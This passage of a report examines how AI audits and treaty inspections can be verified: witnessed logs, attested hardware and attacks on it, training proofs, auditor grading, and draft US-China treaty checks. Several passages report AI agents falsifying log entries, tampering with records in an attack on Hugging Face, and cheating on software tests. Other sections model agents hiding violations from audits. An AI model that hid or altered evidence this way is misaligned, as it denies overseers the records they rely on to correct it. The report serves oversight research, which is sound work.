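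The witness protects only what it has already covered. If it collects the numbers at midnight, the manager has until midnight on Friday to change nine hours to nine minutes. Collecting them every minute leaves him much less time. A developer also has to set up the witness before anything goes wrong, so before anyone deploys the agents, *HANSARD* fixes how strong the evidence can be.

Witnessing can also make it harder for people to lie in records they write themselves. If OpenAI had sent a witness the fingerprints of its reviewers' notes every night in August and September, a reviewer could still have written a false note, but he would have had to write it at the time, before he knew what Australia would ask or which other records would come to light.

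A witness cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. It also cannot show that the server wrote the three lines, because an engineer could have typed them before the witness collected the numbers.

### Records made inside attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called an *enclave* or *trusted execution environment*, that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The developer could run its logging program there:

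1. The processor loads the program into the enclave and computes a fingerprint of its code.
2. The program creates a secret key for signing log entries.
3. The processor issues an attestation, which links that key to the program's fingerprint. It signs this with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The program signs each entry, and a witness stores the latest fingerprint of the chain as before.

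The auditor checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the program's fingerprint with that of code she has read. She then checks the signatures on the entries. An engineer who types fake entries in the server's format can't sign them, so her check exposes them. She still needs the witness, because a supplier can withhold or delete signed entries.

None of these mechanisms ensures that the input is true or complete. If staff switch the filter off through a console that bypasses the logging program, the attested log will be missing nine hours. If a faulty filter blocks nothing but reports that it is on, the program will sign the false report. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a real safety package that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded. Attestation alone would not have caught this, because the package contained the expected code.

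A complete and truthful log can also leave responsibility unclear. *HANSARD* calls one form of this *attribution laundering*, in which interchangeable agents divide up a harmful act and removing any one of them would have made no difference. This presumably includes attacks like the one on Hugging Face, where another agent could often have taken over a task.

### Attested audits and attacks on the chips

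An enclave can also run the audit itself. The auditor sends in encrypted test questions, the developer sends in an encrypted model, and the enclave releases only the score and an attestation. The attestation contains fingerprints of the model, the questions and the testing code. This setup prevents the developer from tailoring its answers to the questions and the auditor from stealing the model. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype and ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1.

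Developers have also begun to try confidential testing. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a review from a research lab that studies AI and normative theory, describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes three Google DeepMind researchers who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" and expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. Even with hidden prompts, a developer could still submit a safer model than the one its customers use. To rule this out, the public service would also have to attest its model, and the two models' fingerprints would have to match.

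Attested audits need little extra computing. Phala Network, which offers confidential computing, found in 2024 that the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed typical language model queries by less than 7%. Most of the work is probably in adapting software and reading the code that the attestation covers.

More seriously, people with physical access have broken the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and watched the encrypted traffic. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, which helped them extract secret keys, including keys that sign attestations on Intel machines. They could then forge attestations, which they also used to undermine Nvidia's confidential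 mode. Shortly before, another team had shown an attack on older memory with a device that cost about $50.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks. That may be reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a cloud company and worries about hackers. It is much less reassuring for an auditor, because the party she is auditing may own the building where the server sits. She would also get no warning of a forgery, because a forged attestation made with a real key looks exactly like a true one.

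An auditor can reduce the risk by running the audit on machines in someone else's data centre, or by sealing the servers in cases that show whether anyone has opened them, as nuclear inspectors do with stores of uranium. Any treaty that relies on monitoring chips would have the same weakness.

### Proofs about training

An auditor may want to know what data a developer used to train a model, or whether the developer used as little computing as it declared. One approach is to repeat part of the training. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and sends fingerprints of the weights and the training data to a witness. Later, the auditor picks a few stretches of the training at random, reruns each from the weights saved at its start, and checks whether the stated data lead to the weights saved at its end.

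If the developer divides the run into 1,000 stretches and lies about 5% of them, an auditor who repeats 60 stretches has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one lie. This takes about 6% of the original computing, or roughly $6 million for a run that cost $100 million. If the developer lies about only one stretch, the auditor's chance of catching it falls to 6%, even though a small amount of bad data may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

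Repetition is also inexact, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and the differences grow over many steps. The auditor therefore has to accept results that are close but not identical. In 2022 and 2023, researchers showed that a cheat could exploit this tolerance to pass the check without having done the training. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip by recording how the first chip had rounded its numbers. The largest language model they tested had 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by current standards.

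A *zero-knowledge proof* lets an auditor check that the developer carried out the training as stated, without repeating any of it or seeing the data or the weights. The developer computes a short mathematical proof, and the auditor verifies it. Producing the proof is slow. A 2024 system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, though checking the result took a fraction of a second. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days, and a model with 100 billion parameters is 10,000 times larger than the one Kaizen handled.

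Proving that a finished model produced a particular answer is easier than proving how the model was trained. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove an answer from a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. But in October 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander judged that the technique was not ready for production use with the most advanced models.

Even a perfect proof of training would cover only the run the developer declared. It could not rule out a second, secret run.

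### What each level of AI audit takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues intended their AI Assurance Levels as a measure of how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company tells her.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What she still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly a particular system | Much of the information the company supplies, and its good faith |
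| 2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements, but still its good faith |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | That no serious deception has escaped her checks |
| 4 | The same range, closely enough to rule out materially significant deception | Nothing that could hide a deception of that size |

They describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI generally, and they recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say the two highest levels are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

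Attacks on enclaves and the resources that proofs require help explain the technical obstacle. To rule out deception, an auditor needs records that the company could not have fabricated, and today's strongest records depend on hardware that its owner can break. There is also an organisational obstacle. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, so they want continuous automated monitoring as well as periodic visits. METR's six-person team embedded at Anthropic could hardly do all of this for a whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies, governments and philanthropists pay for research and for trials of level 3, with level 4 to follow.

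### Grading the auditor, the tools and the evidence

The assurance levels describe an audit as a whole. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead give three separate grades from 0 to 3, so that a strong auditor can't make up for weak evidence.

*Principal independence* concerns who controls the auditor. The grade is 0 if the operators review themselves, 1 if another team in the same company reviews them, and 2 if the company pays an outside firm to do it. The grade is 3 if a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has enforceable rights of access.

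*Substrate independence* grades how little technology the auditor shares with the system it audits. An auditing model from the same family as the audited one, with the same tools and safeguards, gets a 0. A different version with shared tools gets a 1, and a different vendor's model and tools get a 2. To get a 3, the two must share no component trained on data, and the auditor must get its data by a separate route. If the company won't disclose which components it uses, the grade can't exceed 1.

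*Evidence independence* follows the mechanisms already described. The table applies it to the filter log. A chain that only the developer holds is grade 1, the same as ordinary logs, because the developer can rebuild it.

| Problem with the log | Grade 0: the agent's own account | Grade 1: the company's log | Grade 2: signed entries and a witness | Grade 3: attested hardware as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
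| An AI agent rewrites its account | Hidden | Shows | Shows | Shows |
| Staff change entries after the witness has stored the fingerprint | Hidden | Hidden | Shows | Shows |
| The company invents entries before that | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Shows |
| Someone breaks the attested hardware | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| The log covers only part of what happened | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

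Because of the last row, Ghanem and Al-Bander want a separate statement of coverage for every important record. It should give the population the record came from, whether the observation finished, and what the collector left out and why. In 74 cases in Certisyn's data, for example, its software had stopped reading at a limit of about 8.4 million bytes. The resulting fingerprints were correct but may have covered only the first part of each file.

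The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weak point: a compliant auditor, a blind spot that the auditing model shares, or a record that can be altered. But a 2 for the auditor and a 2 for the evidence may not be equally good, so Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to publish all three grades. Readers learn much more from all three than from the lowest alone.

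They have not graded METR's investigation at OpenAI, so the following grades are only an application of their rubric:

- **Principal: 2.** METR is a separate organisation and took no fee, but OpenAI supplied computing credits and METR had no enforceable right to the data.
- **Substrate: 0.** GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and had also run some of the agents under investigation.
- **Evidence: 1.** The transcripts were OpenAI's own logs, with no outside witness. Even this is generous for the transcripts in which agents had managed to falsify entries.

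The overall grade is 0, which seems harsh for such careful work. A 0 suits the findings that rested on the model's searches, but the findings that a researcher checked by hand deserve a 1, because the evidence was the weakest point for those findings. METR did better on coverage, since it described how OpenAI had selected the transcripts and which parts were missing.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also give a formula for how little a second opinion may add. If the errors of n auditing models have correlation ρ, the models are worth

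n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of models is ever worth more than two. In one test that they cite, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. The judges were rating text, so the figure for audits may be different.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's estimates of how many faults an audit finds need more caution, because they are calculated from inputs that the two assumed and did not measure. In this calculation, an internal team uses the same model family as the audited agent and reads ordinary logs. Of the faults that the agent missed and that leave a trace in those logs, the team catches and reports 5.9%, which is a 9.9% chance of noticing a fault multiplied by a 60% chance of reporting it. Other plausible inputs give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

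In the model, an internal team with independent tools and attested records also does better than an outside firm that uses the audited company's model family, finding 51.6% of faults in the worst case compared with 8.9%. I would not choose an auditor on this basis. If the internal team reported only 10% of what it found, because the findings embarrassed its own managers, its figure would fall to about 8.6%, slightly below the outside firm's.

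A more robust result concerns records that a company invents before any witness sees them. The main model does not include this kind of fault. When Ghanem and Al-Bander add it, audits with an evidence grade of 2 or below never detect it, regardless of who conducts them or what tools they use.

### When more audits lead to more hiding

The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden showed in an October 2026 working paper that more frequent audits may not expose more violations if the audited party can erase evidence. According to Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, their model has an AI agent that may break a rule and may also spend effort hiding the violation from the company that runs the agent. More audits deter some agents, but give those that still break the rule a stronger reason to hide it.

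In an example with invented numbers, an agent gains 10 points by breaking a rule and loses 100 if an audit finds the evidence. If it spends 3 points on hiding the evidence, an audit finds it only 20% of the time.

| Share of tasks audited | Expected cost without hiding | Expected cost with hiding | What the agent does | Share of violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 3.4 | Breaks the rule openly | 2% |
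| 5% | 5 | 4 | Breaks the rule and hides it | 1% |
| 20% | 20 | 7 | Breaks the rule and hides it | 4% |
| 40% | 40 | 11 | Obeys the rule | None occur |

When the audit rate rises from 2% to 5%, the share of violations found falls by half. A manager who looked only at the number of violations found might think behaviour had improved. That might be partly true, because an agent that stood to gain only 3 points from breaking the rule would do so at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

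If the agent could not hide the evidence, auditing slightly more than 10% of tasks would be enough to deter it. If it could erase everything for 3 points, it would keep a profit of 7 points no matter how often it was audited or how large the penalty was. In Gans and Holden's model, even infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent, but only if the evidence survives, the agent can't tell in advance which tasks will be audited, and the penalty is large enough. A witnessed log outside the agent's control helps the evidence survive.

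The same reasoning should apply to a developer that hides incidents from a regulator. The earlier calculation about fines used a fixed chance of discovery, but a developer that controls its own logs can lower that chance. A higher fine might then lead the developer to delete logs more thoroughly.

*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The more credible a check on their records is, the more reason the agents have to tamper with those records, provided they can reach them. The agents expected the scorer to read the transcripts, and their tampering might have worked if it had. To that extent, the evaluation was protected because the scorer did not read them. The paper favors decoys, such as false credentials that raise an alarm when used, because they make agents more cautious without giving them a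 record to attack. How much more cautious the agents become depends on how likely they think they are to be caught, which is only an assumption in the model.

This is all theory, and real models may not weigh consequences this way. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested whether AI models would cheat under pressure to pass software tests, and recorded every action where the models could not reach the record. About a third of the agents that cheated considered in their reasoning whether someone would catch them. Yet a threat of review deterred only one of the models registered for the experiment, while a single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. A developer can easily add that sentence, but still needs the protected record to check whether its agents obeyed.

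## Draft AI treaties and the evidence their inspectors would receive

A government can order a developer to keep records that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, but it has no such power over a rival government, which would control the data centres, the engineers and perhaps the chip factories. Several research groups have tried to work out what treaty inspectors could still check.

A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, has written a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, and require approval for runs above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have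 to be in a declared facility.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. The drafters concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and that their thresholds are guesses.

### What inspectors would collect and what others would give them

American and Chinese inspectors would be present at every training run that needs approval, and either country's inspectors could refuse approval. At declared data centres, the Technical Body could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It could also rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results match. If it could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

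Most of these checks start from what a country declares. Each country would have 120 days to register its large chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, and would update the register every 90 days. It would give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Before a training run that needs approval, it would give the Technical Body the code and supervised access to the data.

The Technical Body would rely mainly on national intelligence services and whistleblowers to find what nobody has declared. Scher and colleagues decided against giving it its own spies, because that would be unprecedented and governments already have strong reasons to watch their rivals.

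Under the START and INF nuclear treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on the IAEA, which monitors over 700 declared facilities. But according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. The draft combines the two models by having a shared body coordinate the monitoring while the United States and China each run their own verification.

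Smaller countries could probably count on the United States to look hard for Chinese violations, and on China to look hard for American ones. But both powers would also have a motive to exaggerate what they found, as with the Niger letters. If the two quietly agreed to ignore a violation, no other member could force an inspection.

The draft's protections for sources conflict with its rule on sharing evidence. Members must not punish whistleblowers and must offer them asylum, and the Technical Body may reveal their identities only when strictly necessary. But the Body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden data centre, China would receive her report, and even without her name, the details might leave only a few people who could have written it. A foreign intelligence service would face the same problem if it passed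 on information from a source inside an American laboratory.

The Technical Body could instead give the accused government only a summary. But then the United States and China would have to trust the Body not to leave out anything important, and the no-filtering rule seems designed to make that trust unnecessary.

### Challenge inspections and false accusations

A *challenge inspection* is a visit to a suspected site at another member's request. The draft allows one only if there is "credible information" about dangerous AI activities and every Council member consents. The host country must then let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

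The consensus rule is a serious weakness because an accused Council member does not have to step aside, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. That inference is harder to justify when the treaty gives the accused country a veto.

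The draft has very little on how to check an accusation. It doesn't define "credible", require the accuser to hand over original documents, or give the accused a right to see them. An accused country must acknowledge a formal complaint within 36 hours and respond to it within five days, which may not be enough time to prove that a file was forged.

There is no specific penalty for a false accusation either. Whistleblowers are protected only if they act in good faith, but governments that submit intelligence face no such condition. A country could complain to the Council about a malicious accuser, but an accuser that was a Council member could block any action by objecting.

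The draft allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort if there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The attacker must publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions for stopping, but it does not have to publish its evidence. The Council reviews the attack only afterwards. A country that claimed an emergency would not have to wait even as long as the IAEA took to check the forged Niger letters before it attacked.

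Negotiators could fix some of this fairly easily by requiring the accuser to supply originals or explain why it can't, and by penalising it for accusations it knew were false, but not for honest mistakes.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues examine how one country could verify another's claims about work that takes thousands of AI chips several months. Their working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, proposes six layers of verification. Any one layer, if complete, should be enough to verify compliance, and the others would provide backup. The pairings in the table's last column are partly inference.

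| Layer | Who controls it | How a cheating state could mislead it | What might expose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | The inspected state runs the chips, and a chip company designs them | Break the security so that chips sign false records | Network or power readings that do not fit the records |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Both sides vet the taps, which sit in the inspected state's building | Encrypt the traffic or use cables without taps | Power readings, or a technician who did the wiring |
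| Sensors for power and heat, with reruns of sample work | Both sides vet the sensors, and a secure cluster does the reruns | Hide a small run within the margin of error, or declare invented work that passes the reruns | Network taps or the chips' own records |
| Whistleblowers | The verifier runs the reporting channel, but the staff live under the inspected state | Use a few loyal people and watch them closely | Missing chips, or foreign intelligence |
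| Interviews | The verifier asks the questions | Coach the staff to lie | A whistleblower, or records that contradict them |
| National intelligence | The verifying state's own agencies | Hide the work or plant false leads | An inspection of the site |

The layers that rely on people could start soon, but those that rely on hardware need years of development. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around today's versions of the hardware layers. Chip security has a poor record even against researchers with small budgets, as the attacks on attested hardware showed.

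A state could also cheat at a secret data centre, where the taps and sensors would record nothing because they are only in declared ones. To prevent secret sites, a verifier would have to track chips from the factory onwards, or require chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. Chips that already exist are a problem for both methods. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

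The layers may also fail together. If each of the six had a 50% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, at least one would catch it about 98% of the time. But a small, loyal team might defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and foreign spies at once. If those three layers always succeed or fail together, the chance of detection drops to 94%, or to 50% at a secret site where none of the hardware layers works.

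Team size matters a great deal. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each member of a team that size independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. For a team of 20, it would be 18%. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, a secret project may need fewer people, which would weaken all three of these layers.

### Equipment that either side could have altered

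China would worry that American-built sensors in a Chinese data centre could also be used for spying or sabotage, while the Americans would worry that Chinese-built sensors gave false readings.

Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use devices with the same simple, public design. The inspected country would scan the devices, take some apart and limit what data they could send. The verifier would put the devices in cases that show tampering and inspect a random sample.

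The countries could also make more devices than they need and choose at random which to install and which to dismantle for inspection. If one side had secretly altered 10 out of 200 devices and 50 were dismantled, the other side would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device. If only one were altered, the chance would be 25%. The method fails if the alteration is too well hidden for experts to recognise.

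Rerunning a rival's work is harder, because the verifier needs the rival's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. One proposed solution is a data centre that both sides secure. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and operates the computers, while the inspected country controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. The data centre can take in a large amount of data but releases only a short answer, such as "matches" or "does not match".

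The verifier may still have to run some tests on the rival's type of chip, which might contain a hidden flaw. The verifier could repeat the work on its own chips and check that the results roughly agree. Simulating the suspect chip in software would avoid the problem, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this could cost about 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself. Simulation would therefore suit only very small tests.

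Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this kind of shared computing infrastructure "a tall order". They are more hopeful that physical access can replace technology that does not exist yet. For example, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, because a distant chip takes longer to reply. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could use it in another device to make the chip appear to be somewhere it isn't. Inspectors who count the chips and install cameras avoid this problem and could start immediately.

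### Following one accusation

Suppose a government gives the Technical Body 40 pages of emails and purchase orders in August. The documents describe an illegal training run in a rival country that April, which used 2,000 H100s for 20 days in a closed textile factory. If the chips ran at half their top speed in a common low-precision format, they did about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the limit.

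The Technical Body should first ask for the original files, find out how the accuser got them, and compare them with genuine documents from the same offices. It can also test the claims in the documents, even if it never learns who wrote them.

| Check | If the result supports the accusation | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Someone in the accused country wrote about such a run, but it may have been only a plan | Forged documents prove nothing about the run, which may still have happened |
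| Chip records | If chips named in the documents are missing from their declared site, the country has broken the rules on chips, whatever it used them for | If cameras show that the chips never moved, the documents are wrong about them, but the country may have others |
| Power records | Something at the factory used a lot of electricity, which need not have been AI chips | If there was no extra power or heat, the run almost certainly did not happen there on those dates |
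| Interviews | A technician's account is strong evidence if it includes details that inspectors can confirm | Denials mean little, especially with an official in the room |
| Inspection | More than 16 undeclared H100s are a violation, but proving the training run requires logs or saved models | An empty factory means little if the country had months to clear it |

Serial numbers that match the chip register are weaker evidence if the accuser is the United States or China, because the Technical Body gives both countries the register and a forger in either government could copy real numbers from it. The Technical Body should look for details that the accuser could not have taken from the Body's files, such as damage to a particular server that inspectors later find.

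The usefulness of the power check depends heavily on the site. With cooling, 2,000 H100s might use 2.8 megawatts, which would stand out at a closed factory but could be hidden by normal fluctuations at an aluminium smelter that uses several hundred megawatts. The source of the records also matters, because the accused government may control the electricity company and the accuser may have supplied the satellite images of heat from the roof. A commercial satellite company with no connection to either side would be a better source.

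Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing cooling technicians and equipment sellers as well as AI researchers. Inspectors could ask each person separately who installed the factory's new transformer and when. People who have rehearsed a denial may not have agreed on such details, though honest people also misremember them.

In an example with invented numbers, the Technical Body initially puts the probability that the accusation is true at 10%. Documents like these are twice as likely to appear if the accusation is true, which raises the probability to 18%. The factory's power use is ten times as likely if the accusation is true, which raises it to 69%. If half of guilty countries would have cleared the site by August, then finding no chips there lowers the probability only to 53%.

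If the run had still been under way when the accusation arrived, and officials had watched the exits, perhaps 5% of guilty countries could have cleared the site in time. Finding the same empty factory would then lower the belief to 10%. So the 24-hour deadline is very useful against a current violation, but it can't make up for documents that arrive four months late.

### Spying and software

Governments have good reason to fear that inspectors will spy. A visit to a data centre may reveal trade secrets or military work, and a chip register could be used to pick targets. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from training sites, and allows less physical access at sensitive facilities. Reduced access may be necessary to get armies and intelligence agencies to agree, but a cheating government could hide a secret project at one of these facilities. The Technical Body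 would still have to confirm that no banned work took place there, using automated checks that are not yet secure enough.

A more basic objection is that software, like Iran's computer modelling of a bomb, may leave inspectors nothing to measure. The draft would also ban some research into better training methods, and a few people could do some of that research on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and propose interviews and monitoring of researchers' jobs. These methods might find a former laboratory team that has moved to a military institute, but would probably miss two researchers with a new idea.

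Such research would also weaken the checks on hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 37 in three years. They think intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but that finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Their main argument for restricting research is that it would make violations harder to detect in this way.

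### The American and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Little is publicly known about how either government would check what the other reports.

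The channel resembles an early step towards the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. In their outline, the two countries start by setting up secure communications, exchanging confidential reports on their most important AI systems and giving notice of major training runs, with inspections coming later.

Even without inspectors, a government could check some of the reports it received. If the United States told China that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese server, China could search that server's logs, as Australia did after OpenAI's email. If the report was instead that an American company had paused a training run, China would have to rely on its own intelligence or take the report on trust.
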